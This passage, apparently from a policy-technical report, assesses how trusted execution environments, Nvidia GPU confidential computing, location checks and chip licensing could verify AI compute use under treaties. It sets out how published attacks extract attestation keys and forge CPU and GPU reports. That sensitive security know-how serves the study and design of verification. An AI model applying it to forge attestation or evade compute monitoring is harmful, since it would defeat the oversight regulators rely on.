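The last column is the most useful for a verifier choosing among existing products. None of the four attacks obtained an attestation key from a Zen 4 or Zen 5 processor, so AMD's current attestation reports are more trustworthy than Intel's. This advantage doesn't extend to the software that a report describes, because TEE.fail extracted keys from such software.

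### Corrupting the chip's work without a key

A prover can also corrupt what the chip signs or protects without extracting the key. BadRAM, published in 2024, made a memory module misreport its capacity, so that two addresses led to the same data. Wilke's dissertation describes how brief access to the memory modules was then enough to forge SEV-SNP attestation reports, and Eclypsium notes that compromised start-up firmware could also enable the attack. AMD responded with a start-up check for duplicate addresses, and Asad and colleagues say that the attestation report shows whether the check ran. Battering RAM gets past such checks because its interposer starts redirecting addresses only after the checks have run. Two newer attacks use only software. Fabricked misdirects traffic inside an AMD processor while SEV-SNP is starting, and StackWarp exploits a fault in how two threads share a core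 to corrupt a CVM's data or divert its program. Shen and Qin report that AMD has fixed flaws of this type with updates that carry higher version numbers. The versioned keys then let a verifier refuse reports from older firmware, except on Milan chips whose root seed may have leaked.

### The vendors' case for leaving physical attacks out

Intel and AMD treat the three memory attacks as out of scope, and they have a reasonable case. Intel points to a technical paper from 2021, four years before WireTap, in which it said that against an attacker with physical access, its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality and no protection against altered or replayed data. Because Intel never promised more, it does not plan to list the attacks in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The vendors also gave up the stronger encryption for a practical reason, which was that it did not scale to large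 virtual machines.

Asad and colleagues argue that TEE.fail, Battering RAM and BadRAM confirm the vendors' choice of threat model, because the attacks show that physical possession breaks the guarantees, as the vendors had said. They also note that the company running a cloud server usually both owns the hardware and operates the hypervisor, so SEV-SNP trusts the company as hardware owner but distrusts it as hypervisor operator.

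That division suits a cloud provider, which would risk its business by fitting interposers to its own servers. It fails in compute-use reporting, where the same party fills both roles and is the one under suspicion. A company or state that has decided to hide a training run has a motive to tamper that the cloud provider lacks, and $1,000 is trivial compared with the cost of the chips.

Intel advises parties who rely on attestation to understand how the platforms they trust are physically protected, and says that owners can show which platforms they control by identifying the certificates they hold. Proof that a well-known cloud company controls a machine is useful to a bank that rents it, but a verifier of AI compute use learns only that the party under suspicion controls the machine, which the verifier already knew. TEE Anchor has the same problem, because Sakurai assumes that the attacker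 can't reach machines at the trusted organisation's site and makes that organisation responsible for its own physical security. Lists of approved machines therefore help a verifier only if someone other than the prover guards those machines.

### What the integrity mode adds

Intel says the integrity mode of its memory encryption gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, which redirect memory accesses. In this mode, the processor stores a short cryptographic check value with each block of data and recalculates it when reading the block back. If an interposer has substituted a different block, the two values should differ, and the processor detects the change.

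The mode is available on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on the Xeon 6 models with performance cores. Battering RAM was demonstrated on third-generation Intel machines, so owners of the servers known to be vulnerable can't turn the mode on. On newer machines, the mode should make a DDR5 version of Battering RAM considerably harder to build, because the interposer would have to reproduce the check values along with the data.

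It offers no comparable protection against TEE.fail, which was demonstrated on a fifth-generation Xeon. A passive interposer changes no data, so every check value is still correct. Preventing the leak would require ciphertext that doesn't repeat. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't make that change to existing processors with a microcode update (a vendor patch to a processor's internal instructions), because the encryption engine is fixed in hardware. In September 2026, almost a year after TEE.fail, Sakurai still considered it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

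### Why revocation comes too late

When a key leaks, the vendor can add its certificate to a revocation list, and verifiers who check the list will reject the key's signatures. This works only if the vendor learns of the leak. In the cloud, the victim of a theft has reason to report it, but a prover who extracts the key from its own server is the only party who knows and has no reason to report it.

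The verifier can't discover the leak by examining the reports. A forged report's signature passes the same check as a genuine one, the certificates are the same, and every field contains the value an honest machine would report. Chuang and colleagues used absurd measurements to demonstrate the forgery, but a cheating prover would use the expected ones. If the real chip and a forger both sent reports, contradictions between them might reveal the forgery. The prover can avoid that risk by controlling which reports the verifier receives.

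Even a reported leak takes time to act on. Sakurai notes that vendor revocation starts with a notification to the vendor, whose list may be slow to change. *TEE Anchor* speeds up revocation by letting the organisation that manages a machine withdraw its own endorsement. This helps a cloud company that finds an interposer in one of its racks, but it doesn't help a verifier when the prover is the organisation that manages the machine.

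Vendors can also respond more broadly by updating the firmware, which changes both AMD's and Intel's keys. This works after a software flaw, because the update removes the flaw, but not against TEE.fail, because the updated machine encrypts its memory as before and the prover can extract the new key in the same way. More frequent updates would force the prover to repeat the attack, which would take minutes per server. On Milan the prover wouldn't need to repeat it, because the root seed yields all future keys.

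The remaining option is for verifiers to reject whole product lines. This is feasible for Milan because AMD has sold two later generations that resist the attack, though it would be expensive for anyone still running Milan servers. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* estimates that TEE.fail affects every TDX-capable Intel processor since the fourth Xeon generation, so a verifier that refused them all would have no TDX reports left to accept. That would be a drastic step, because honest provers would also lose their means of proving compliance.

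Another weakness of revocation is that it leaves earlier reports in doubt. A server that reports hourly sends 8,760 attestation reports in a year. If the verifier learns at the end of the year that the server's key has leaked, it can reject the next report, but it doesn't know when the leak occurred. It can tell from the nonces when each report arrived, but not whether the chip or a forger signed it. To find out which reports were true, the verifier would need evidence that doesn't depend on the key, such as independent records of the server's power use.

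## What changes when the work runs on AI accelerators

Most AI arithmetic happens on accelerators, not on the main processors that AMD and Intel protect. The best-documented protection for accelerators is Nvidia's Confidential Computing, which covers its GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common type of AI accelerator). A protected GPU has its own signing key and can prove it is genuine. But its attestation report covers only its firmware and settings, so the verifier still depends on a CVM on the main processor to learn what the GPU was used for.

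### How the protection reaches the GPU

Confidential Computing requires AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX. The CVM runs Nvidia's driver, which configures the GPU and sends it work. Nvidia has published an outline of the design but keeps most of the firmware closed. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) filled in many of the details in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting traffic between the driver and an H100 and comparing it with Nvidia's patents. The GPU becomes available for protected work in four steps.

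1. The GPU starts from permanent code, and each stage checks Nvidia's signature on the next stage's firmware. The GPU also blocks the host from most of its control registers and from the protected part of its memory.
2. The driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret through a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which lets two parties create a common key over a line that others can read. On the H100, they derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic.
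3. The CVM requests an attestation report from the GPU. It checks the signature against Nvidia's certificates, asks an Nvidia server whether any have been revoked, and compares the measurements with reference values from Nvidia.
4. If everything matches, the CVM can let the GPU accept work.

Nvidia fuses a key into each GPU during manufacture to give it an identity. The GPU derives its attestation key by combining a fused secret with measurements of its firmware, so different firmware produces a different key. Shen and Qin recommended a similar approach to AMD after extracting the root seed from its Milan processors.

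The GPU's report contains 64 measurements of its firmware and configuration. The report can't identify the AI program, because the GPU produces it before that program runs. The firmware is closed, so the verifier can't rebuild it to work out the correct measurements and has to accept Nvidia's reference values. The verifier must therefore trust Nvidia as well as AMD or Intel.

A GPU cannot read a CVM's private memory, so the CVM encrypts data for the GPU and places it in ordinary shared memory. The GPU then fetches and decrypts it. Results return the same way. The encryption includes a number that changes with every message, so identical data produces different ciphertext, and the receiver rejects altered or replayed messages. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, call it unacceptable for repeated data to look the same on the connection between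 processor and GPU. However, before the data reaches that connection, it sits in the CVM's private memory, where ciphertext does repeat.

Nvidia's threat model is broader than AMD's or Intel's. It includes "basic physical attacks", and one of its goals is to stop interposers on the processor–GPU connection or on DDR memory from leaking data or code. It excludes sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service. However, Nvidia relies on AMD and Intel to encrypt the DDR memory. Two months after the white paper's August 2025 update, TEE.fail showed that a cheap interposer could defeat that encryption.

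### H100 and Blackwell

Large AI models need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's fast direct connection. The two generations protect these exchanges differently.

| | H100, single-GPU mode | H100, Protected PCIe mode | B200 and B300 (Blackwell) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs per CVM | 1 | 8 | Up to 8 |
| Traffic between processor and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Traffic between GPUs over NVLink | Not used | Unencrypted | Encrypted |
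| Memory in the GPU package | Unencrypted | Unencrypted | Probably unencrypted |

The last entry is uncertain because sources disagree. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, write that the B100, another Blackwell GPU, encrypts its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory inside the GPU package. They had tested only the H100, because no cloud provider offered the B100 with Confidential Computing. Tinfoil (2026) says that HBM remains unencrypted. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention NVLink encryption among Blackwell's additions, but not HBM encryption. According to Nvidia's release notes, the RTX PRO 6000, also a Blackwell product, encrypts traffic to its memory. But that memory is outside the GPU package, so this doesn't establish whether the B200 encrypts its HBM.

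Unencrypted HBM may still be harder to spy on than encrypted DDR5. DDR5 modules plug into slots, where an interposer fits easily. Reaching HBM requires opening the GPU package, which Gu and colleagues say carries a high risk of destroying the chip. HBM also holds mostly workload data, so encrypting it would mainly protect the verifier's confidential tests and cloud clients' data.

Confidential computing can now span several GPUs. Some governance papers say it can't, which was true of the H100's first software releases, when each CVM could use only one GPU. Protected PCIe mode later raised the limit to eight, but without encrypting NVLink. On Blackwell, NVLink encryption depended on a later driver release, and a user in the Nvidia forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* confirmed that it worked on eight B200s. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance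 on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) has since reported measurements of both training and inference on such a server.

### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid, of Confidential.ai, ran the same workloads on the same machine with protection on and off.

| Work | Hardware | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, well configured | 4 B200s | 1.5% less output |
| Inference, well configured | 8 B200s | About 3% less output |
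| Inference with short answers | 8 B200s | 14% less output |
| Inference with unmodified software | 1 B200 | 34–39% less output |
| Training with 16-bit numbers | 8 B200s | 11–13% more time |
| Training with 8-bit numbers | 8 B200s | 24% more time |

Chrapek and colleagues measured losses of 4 to 8 per cent for inference on one H100. In *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, Nvidia reports losses of 1 to 7.5 per cent on the B300. Nvidia has an interest in reporting low losses, but its results are close to the independent ones.

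The GPUs do arithmetic at almost full speed under protection, and the delays come from communication. Each command to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. One unmodified inference program sent about 185 commands for every round of output, which should add 2.2 milliseconds per round. Asad and Grunseid measured 2.28. Bundling the commands together removes most of this delay. Encrypting NVLink, the connection between GPUs, reduces its bandwidth by 10 to 18 per cent, and software cannot remove most of that loss. This slows training more than inference because GPUs constantly exchange intermediate results during training.

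At these rates, a 100-day training run would take 111 to 113 days with 16-bit numbers and 124 days with 8-bit numbers. That is far less time than it would take under a software defence such as CipherGuard, but even with 16-bit numbers, a company with 10,000 accelerators would still need more than 1,000 extra to finish in 100 days.

Nvidia turns off the GPU's performance counters in the fully protected mode of Confidential Computing because they could reveal what the GPU is doing, but leaves them on in a development mode. As with AMD's counters, hiding activity from the host also deprives a verifier of possible evidence of how much work the chip did.

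### Six paths between the CVM and the GPU

Gu and colleagues identified six types of data path between the CVM and the GPU and examined what a hostile host could see or change on each.

| Data path | What is protected | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Management commands | Contents of commands and replies | Queue positions and message headers |
| Transfers through the GPU's management processor | Contents | Possibly the size, through timing |
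| Memory error reports | Contents | When a new error occurs |
| Memory shared between processor and GPU | Most commands and data | Queues and completion signals of the set-up channel |
| Erasing memory | Commands are signed | Contents of commands, and completion signals |
| AI programs and their data | Unknown, because the software is closed | Unknown |

The exposed items are mostly control structures, small records that the two sides use to find the next message and check whether a task has finished. An attacker who can read these records learns when the GPU receives commands and how it responds. An attacker who can alter them might cause the GPU to skip, repeat or reorder management commands, even though the commands are encrypted. Gu and colleagues call this a partial loss of integrity. On the set-up channel for shared memory, an attacker might be able to direct the GPU to a false list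 of commands, but the GPU should reject those commands because they would lack a valid signature.

The possible timing leak is in transfers through the GPU's management processor. Gu and colleagues recorded 4,394 of these over the lifetime of one CVM. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time whatever their size, but transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. A host that timed the requests could therefore sometimes tell large transfers from small ones. This would reveal much less than the ciphertext attacks that reconstructed neural network inputs.

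The researchers also tested how well the GPU hides its control registers. In protected mode, 99.78 per cent of the fields they read returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. Nvidia has not published what most registers do, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the 1,042 are dangerous.

For compute-use reporting, tampering is more worrying than these leaks, because a prover already knows when its own GPUs are busy. Gu and colleagues, who reported their findings to Nvidia, suggest encrypting the control structures as well as the messages. They tested only one H100, so their results do not show whether Blackwell has the same gaps. Asad and Grunseid measured Blackwell's speed but did not audit its security.

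The path that carries the model, the training data and the instructions for the GPU's arithmetic matters most and is the least understood. Gu and colleagues could see which keys the software requested but not how it used them, so they could only suggest how it ought to work. A treaty verifier might demand access to the source code, and would then have to check that the prover was running that code.

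### A GPU report from another machine

Suppose a verifier wants to confirm that approved software is running on a particular GPU. The processor's attestation report shows that the approved software loaded in a CVM. The GPU's report shows that the GPU is genuine and has the right firmware. But to know that this CVM is using this GPU, the verifier relies on the software in the CVM, which checks the GPU's report and passes it on.

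Chuang and colleagues broke this connection in TEE.fail. They forged the processor's report with the Intel key they had extracted, then took a genuine Nvidia report from another computer and presented it as coming from theirs. This let them run AI work with no protection while passing Nvidia's attestation. They demonstrated this on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running software in TDX. One application hosts programming notebooks and the other provides an interface to a language model.

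The researchers never extracted a key from a GPU. A fresh nonce doesn't prevent the attack, because the forger can forward it to the other computer.

Counting GPU reports gives a verifier only a minimum number of GPUs. Each GPU has a unique identity certificate, so 10,000 reports with different identities show that at least 10,000 genuine GPUs exist and can respond. But the verifier needs an upper limit, and the count omits any GPU from which the prover never requests a report. The reports also don't include the GPUs' locations, so some could come from machines at another site.

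Comparing the identities with an inventory of declared GPUs would expose borrowed reports and duplicates, but it would not show what the declared GPUs are doing. A prover could attach a declared GPU to an unmonitored CVM, obtain a genuine report from the GPU, and combine it with a forged processor report. Every identity would match the inventory while the GPU did undeclared work.

Nvidia's attestation service now checks the GPU's report together with the processor's measurements. This would catch an operator's failure to check the GPU, a flaw WhatsApp's software had before its audit. But checking the two reports together does not prove they came from the same machine, and a forger can supply a false processor report.

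A newer standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), gives a GPU direct access to a CVM's private memory. A trusted component on the processor's side first verifies the GPU's identity and firmware, and the hardware then encrypts the connection. Intel's version is called TDX Connect and AMD's is SEV-TIO.

Nvidia designed Blackwell to support TDISP, but software support has lagged. According to Gu and colleagues, the release notes for Nvidia's 590 driver still listed only transfers through shared memory for both generations. The first parts of the necessary Linux support arrived in February 2026. Later that year, Asad and Grunseid said the hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their system.

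Even when TDISP is available, a remote verifier will probably learn about the link between the processor and the GPU from the processor's attestation report. Someone with Intel's leaked key could forge a report claiming that the link existed. The GPU could sign a statement naming the processor it was connected to, but a forger who held that processor's keys might be able to impersonate it to the GPU. TDISP therefore needs a processor whose keys stay secret from its owner.

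AMD's current processors are a better basis for this reporting than Intel's, because TEE.fail did not obtain AMD's attestation keys. Even on AMD's processors, a prover who stole the monitoring program's connection key could attach any GPU report they liked.

### From one server to 10,000 accelerators

The largest protected group Asad and Grunseid tested was eight GPUs in one confidential virtual machine (CVM). A training run on 10,000 accelerators would need 1,250 such servers, so a valid set of reports from one server would cover 0.08 per cent of the hardware. The reports would show that approved software had loaded on that server and, if the keys were secret, that the software had checked its eight GPUs. They would not show which training run the server belonged to or how many other servers took part.

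Protection also slows data transfer between servers. AI clusters normally use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets network cards read GPU memory directly. Asad and Grunseid explain that confidential mode blocks this, so data has to travel through the main processors at both ends and undergo extra encryption and decryption. They did not measure the effect on speed. For H100 cloud machines, Chrapek and colleagues cite a maximum of 3 gigabytes a second with protection and 40 without.

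A model with 70 billion two-byte weights takes up 140 gigabytes, which would take 3.5 seconds to send between two servers at the faster rate and 47 seconds at the slower one. The actual delay would be smaller, because training software can divide the data among many connections and send some of it while the GPUs calculate. Still, the 11 to 13 per cent measured inside one server is probably too low for a run across 1,250 servers. If TDISP covers both the GPU and the network card, direct transfers could work again within the protected system.

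Protecting more accelerators as a single unit would leave fewer connections outside the protected units. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that the Vera Rubin NVL72 system protects 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs as one unit. At that size, a run on 10,000 GPUs would need 139 units instead of 1,250 eight-GPU units, but the units would still have to communicate over a network.

The monitoring software could link the separate reports by having each CVM check the attestation of the CVMs it will work with, and record their identities, before exchanging data. The training software already needs a list of participants to know where to send its results. The verifier could compare the lists from all 1,250 servers and notice if one had left out a participant or failed to report. If the keys were secure and the software recorded every exchange, this would give the verifier a consistent account of the declared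 run. The lists would not show a separate run on undeclared servers, or work that the declared servers did for another CVM after the run had finished.

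## Which reporting schemes fail when secrets leak

Proposals for compute-use reporting differ in how much they depend on a secret inside the prover's chips. In some, the chip signs a statement, so a prover who learns the signing key can forge statements. In others, the chip checks a permission that the verifier signed elsewhere, which requires no secret in the chip.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four include on-chip verification, four include kill switches, and three include licences enforced by firmware. The four with on-chip verification also use on-site inspectors and off-chip measurements, so none of them relies on signed reports alone.

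### A confidential virtual machine that keeps a log

The most informative scheme puts monitoring software in a CVM and sends every job through it. Before a job starts, the software could hash the model and the data and check that the rules allow the job. When the job ends, it would record the hashes and the amount of computation in a log. Each log entry would also contain a hash of the previous entry. Every hour, the software would sign the latest hash with a key authenticated by the attestation report and send the signed hash to the verifier.

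Such a log would amount to detailed workload verification, the most ambitious kind of report. Heim and colleagues, whose assessment Ansari cites, thought this was not yet possible without looking directly at the customer's code or data, though they expected confidential computing to make it possible.

The log depends on two keys, the attestation key and the key that signs the entries. If either leaks, the prover can write entries for jobs that never ran. The prover still can't change an entry once the verifier has received a later hash in the chain. A cheating prover therefore has to commit to a false account at the time and keep it consistent with any other evidence the verifier collects, such as power records. But a prover who had either key before the first entry could falsify the whole chain.

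Leaked workload data does not make the log entries false, but it can make them worthless if it includes the verifier's confidential tests. The prover can then train its model to pass those tests, and the log will accurately record a pass that doesn't show the model is safe.

A related proposal addresses which chips took part in a run. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that each have a secret cryptographic identity and check one another's identities before exchanging data. A regulator could cap how many chips may connect and change the cap later. This scheme may fail after very few leaks. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could bridge clusters that are supposed to be separate. By contrast, a prover who wants to falsify logs needs a key for every server whose work it misreports.

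### Location from signal delay

A verifier can estimate a chip's location by timing its replies. A landmark server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge, and the chip signs it with its private key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives two milliseconds after the challenge left, the round trip was at most 600 km, so the chip is within 300 km of the server. Several landmarks give overlapping circles, and the chip must be in the area they share.

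Light travels about a third slower in optical fibre, which would reduce the 300 km to 200. The verifier can use the smaller figure only if it is sure that no faster link exists. O'Gara and colleagues note that private lines or satellite connections can be faster than the indirect routes of the ordinary internet, which would make a chip seem closer than it is if the landmarks had been calibrated on internet traffic. A prover can also delay replies, but this only enlarges the circles, and the verifier can assume the worst location within them.

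The scheme is fairly cheap. Ansari reports that Brass and Aarne estimated in 2024 that several dozen landmark servers would be enough, and that setting them up and running them for several years would cost less than a million dollars. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the scheme is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is usually enough to identify the country but not the building.

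Verifying a chip's location by its response delay works only if the private key stays in the chip. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an owner who can read the key can load it onto another chip, which can then answer from a different place. The delay still limits how far away the responding device can be, but the original chip could be anywhere. If many keys leaked, one computer at the declared site could answer for many absent chips. No published attack has yet extracted a key from a GPU, so this weakness in the design has not been shown to affect current accelerators.

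The challenge doesn't depend on the chip's workload, so leaked workload data doesn't affect the location estimate, and the verifier can't learn from an honest reply what the chip is computing. Location checks help with completeness by showing that declared chips are still at their declared sites, where inspectors can count them. But chips in data centres that are disconnected from the internet for security can't reply to the landmarks, and O'Gara and colleagues leave open how to include them.

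### Signed readings from a meter

Compute accounting needs a meter on the chip and a key to sign its readings. Ansari reports that Nvidia's H100 already counts floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power use and the data passing over its connections. Adapting these performance counters would be the cheapest way to build a meter, since the circuits exist. But Ansari considers this the weakest of three approaches against a determined cheat, because the counters are accessible through firmware and Nvidia designed them for debugging. The other two are Petrie's security blocks, described below, and flexHEG, a separate monitoring processor in a sealed enclosure.

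Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, recommends that the meter count clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work, rather than operations. Every AI chip can count them, and most probably have several clocks that the firmware could compare to detect tampering. Petrie's example is an allowance of 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under a week. If that chip can perform at most 10^15 operations a second, it can do no more than about 5.9 × 10^20 operations in that time.

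This figure is an upper bound because idle cycles count too. A large training run might average 4 × 10^14 operations a second, which would make the true total 2.4 × 10^20. The verifier could not tell from the cycle count whether the remaining capacity was idle or used for another job. A count of arithmetic operations would be more accurate but harder to protect.

A signed reading can be false in two ways. If the key leaks, the prover can sign any number. If someone tampers with the meter, the chip puts a valid signature on a wrong number, even if the key stays secret. Petrie suggests taking several readings and checking that they agree. The chip would need to penalise a mismatch, for instance by cancelling its remaining allowance, because otherwise an attacker could keep trying.

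Leaked workload data doesn't change the total a chip reports. It would matter more if the chip also had to label its work as training or something else. Ansari cites a classifier that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, but those workloads were not disguised, and nobody has systematically tested such classifiers on workloads that were. A prover who successfully disguised a workload would get a false label with a valid signature, without needing the signing key.

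### Licences that the chip checks

In offline licensing, the chip works only while it has a valid licence from a regulator. In Petrie's firmware design, a licence is a small file stating how many clock cycles it allows, which chip it is for, and its own serial number. The regulator signs it with a private key. Before accepting it, the chip checks four things:

- The chip number in the licence matches its own.
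- The serial number is higher than that of any licence it has used before.
- The allowance is a sensible number.
- The signature matches the regulator's public key.

The chip then records the serial number, counts down the allowance and stops when it reaches zero.

The regulator's key is public, so a side channel that exposed it would give the prover nothing. It only has to be protected from replacement. Petrie's firmware design stores it in the firmware, where the chipmaker's signature protects it, and O'Gara and colleagues describe it as stored in memory that nobody can modify. Other keys do have to stay secret. Someone who stole the regulator's private key could issue unlimited licences, and someone with the chipmaker's signing key could install firmware that did not require licences. But both keys are kept outside the prover's buildings, beyond the reach of any device the prover attaches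 to its own servers. The regulator can also divide its power among several bodies and require, say, two-thirds of them to sign each licence.

The firmware version does rely on attestation in two places. Chips already sold would need an update, and the regulator would want signed evidence that each chip had installed it and could no longer run the old firmware. Petrie also worries that owners could stockpile licences and use them after the regulator stopped issuing more, and proposes attestation to show that a chip has used up its earlier licences. If a chip's key leaked, its owner could falsify both kinds of evidence. New chips could leave the factory with the firmware installed and old versions blocked, which would remove the need for evidence of the update but would not prevent stockpiling.

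The chip also needs a record of used licences that nobody can reset. Petrie suggests tiny fuses, which the chip can blow but not restore, and thinks existing chips may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If a chip had 100 spare fuses and used one per licence, each licence would have to last about 18 days for the fuses to cover five years. The owner could then keep using the chip for up to about 18 days after the regulator stopped issuing licences. Alternatively, the chip could include a random number in each licence request and accept only a licence that repeats it. This requires no permanent record, but the chip has to send a request every time it starts up.

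Petrie, who did not have access to the details of the chips, estimated in 2024 that a basic version of hardware-enforced licensing might take three months to develop and a more robust one six. Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence, so the principle works commercially. In 2026, Ansari still rated hardware-enforced licensing as "requires R&D".

Licensing produces a kind of report even though the chip signs nothing, because the regulator knows which licences it has issued. If the chips enforce their licence limits, total use can't exceed the sum of the allowances. That cap covers every job on the licensed chips, including any the prover would like to hide, while attestation of a single CVM can't provide such coverage.

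The ceiling is far too high to reveal a hidden job. Ten thousand accelerators, each performing 10^15 operations a second, reach the 10^24 threshold in MIRI's draft treaty in less than 28 hours. A prover with a week's licences for an approved training run could spend one per cent of that time on something else and stay within its allowance. To detect this, the verifier would need a reliable account of the approved run, so it would again depend on the log or some other evidence.

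### Thousands of small security blocks

Firmware licensing has one meter and one mechanism for stopping the chip, so a physical attack on either could defeat it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes replacing them with thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across the chip. Each block independently controls a simple but essential function, such as addition or switching data between paths.

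1. The block generates a nonce, which the chip's owner passes to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
2. The authoriser signs a licence for that nonce.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key in read-only memory, and if it is valid, adds to its allowance.
4. The allowance falls by one with each operation that the block controls. At zero, the block stops.

The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on. If only some blocks have licences, the others stop working and the chip produces wrong results. An attacker therefore has to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control.

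The circuit that checks signatures takes about 9,000 logic gates, or about 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The random number generator adds only about 70 transistors, so each block needs just under 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would need about 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100.

The public key is part of the chip's physical layout, so the main design has no secret that a side channel could expose. It does need a fresh nonce for each licence, because a block that repeated a nonce would accept an old licence again. With 128-bit nonces, accidental repetition is practically impossible. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each, every block licensed twice a day for five years, would use about 36 trillion nonces, and the chance that a new nonce matched any of them would be roughly 1 in 10^25. Deliberate interference with the random number generator is a more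 realistic danger. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness, or using blocks that count their licences with fuses and need no random numbers.

Petrie also sketches blocks that do hold secrets, in case quantum computers break today's public-key signatures. One type shares a 256-bit key with the authoriser. Another uses no cryptography and instead shares 10,000 random bits with the authoriser. Each licence must include 50 of these bits, which the block selects at random. An attacker who kept the first 100 licences would know at most half of the bits. They would know about 25 of the next 50 and have to guess the rest, which could take 2^25 attempts, or about a year at one attempt a second.

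A side channel that exposed these shared secrets would let the prover write licences for the blocks that hold them. Including those blocks is still reasonable, because the chip needs nearly all of its blocks to work and an attacker would also have to defeat the ones that use public keys. With attestation, by contrast, an attacker needs only one stolen key.

The blocks limit use but do not report it. Petrie mentions as future work that each block could sign a record of the computations it allowed, and that these records would together form a log that is hard to falsify. The verifier could then see actual use and not only an upper limit, but every block would need a signing key. Stealing thousands of different keys from a chip should be harder than stealing one, but the scheme would now rely on secrets.

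Honest provers may also object, because nonces have to leave their secure data centres. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes of nonces per chip, though 10,000 nonces of 16 bytes would come to 160 kilobytes. Either amount is far too small to smuggle out a large model but large enough for a cryptographic key, which would be easy to hide among random-looking numbers. A prover would want to inspect the design before allowing the nonces out.

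### Are schemes without secrets safer?

Schemes that depend on keeping a key secret are more vulnerable to side channels than schemes that depend only on preventing tampering. An interposer that passively records memory traffic can expose an attestation key, but it can't add to a chip's allowance or change a public key. The table groups the schemes by what they depend on.

| Scheme | Property relied on | Effect of a leaked key | Effect of leaked workload data |
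|---|---|---|---|
| CVM that logs jobs | Secret attestation and log-signing keys, and all work passing through the log | Prover can write any new entry | Entries stay true, but passing a leaked test proves little |
| Location by signal delay | Secret device key and honest landmarks | Delay locates a copy of the key, not the chip | None |
| Signed counter readings | Secret device key and an honest counter | Prover can report any total | None on the total |
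| Firmware licensing | Intact firmware, meter and licence record | Limit still holds on chips with the firmware installed, but proof of updates and used licences becomes unreliable | None |
| Security blocks with a public key | Intact circuits and fresh nonces | Chip has no secret key to leak | None |
| Security blocks with shared secrets | Intact circuits and a secret in each block | Prover can license the affected blocks | None |

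Here, "leaked key" means a key taken from the prover's hardware. A leak of the authoriser's private key would remove the limit in both kinds of public-key licensing.

Physical tampering is harder to defend against, because an attacker who can alter the chip doesn't need to read anything from it. Petrie accepts that firmware licensing is vulnerable to this and relies on the difficulty of repeating a delicate hardware attack on thousands of chips. With security blocks, the attacker would have to repeat it thousands of times on each chip. The circuits in modern AI chips are also too fine for most circuit-editing tools, and the designer can place the security circuits so close to the essential ones that trying to change one may destroy the other.

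Tampering also tends to leave evidence. A prover who steals a key once can remove the equipment and forge reports from then on, but an altered meter or block has to stay altered for as long as the prover wants the benefit, so an inspector who takes apart a sample of chips might find the alteration. Brief disturbances of the power supply leave no such trace, but the attacker would have to repeat them on thousands of blocks whenever the licence ran out.

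Redundancy doesn't help if all the blocks share a flaw. An error in the signature-checking circuit, or a back door added during design or manufacture, would be present in all 10,000 copies. Some part of the chip might also work without passing through any block. Petrie proposes mixing different designs on one chip, auditing the layout, and dismantling and photographing a sample of finished chips. These are checks on the manufacturer, so a verifier in a rival country would want to take part in them.

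The design is also limited by its stated goal. Petrie wants to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, mainly by a secret project with about a billion dollars, and treats a state adversary as a more ambitious case. In Gloria Z's example, the undeclared work needs only 100 accelerators. An attack too laborious to carry out on 10,000 chips might be feasible on 100, especially for a state. Also, nobody has built the blocks. Petrie notes that hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture and that new accelerators take even longer to displace old ones, so a verifier would have to deal with chips without the blocks for a long time.

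### What US law and Nvidia's software require

American legislators are currently concerned with where chips are rather than what they compute. As introduced in 2025, the Chip Security Act would have required location verification on advanced chips before export, according to The Lobby's *H.R. 3447*. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster later said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

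The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a milder version by 42 votes to 0 that March. As ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) explains, it no longer forced companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a similar text as an addition to the annual defence bill in June. It gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips and lists several kinds that would qualify:

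- **Periodic audits or inventories** at the customer's site. These need no attestation.
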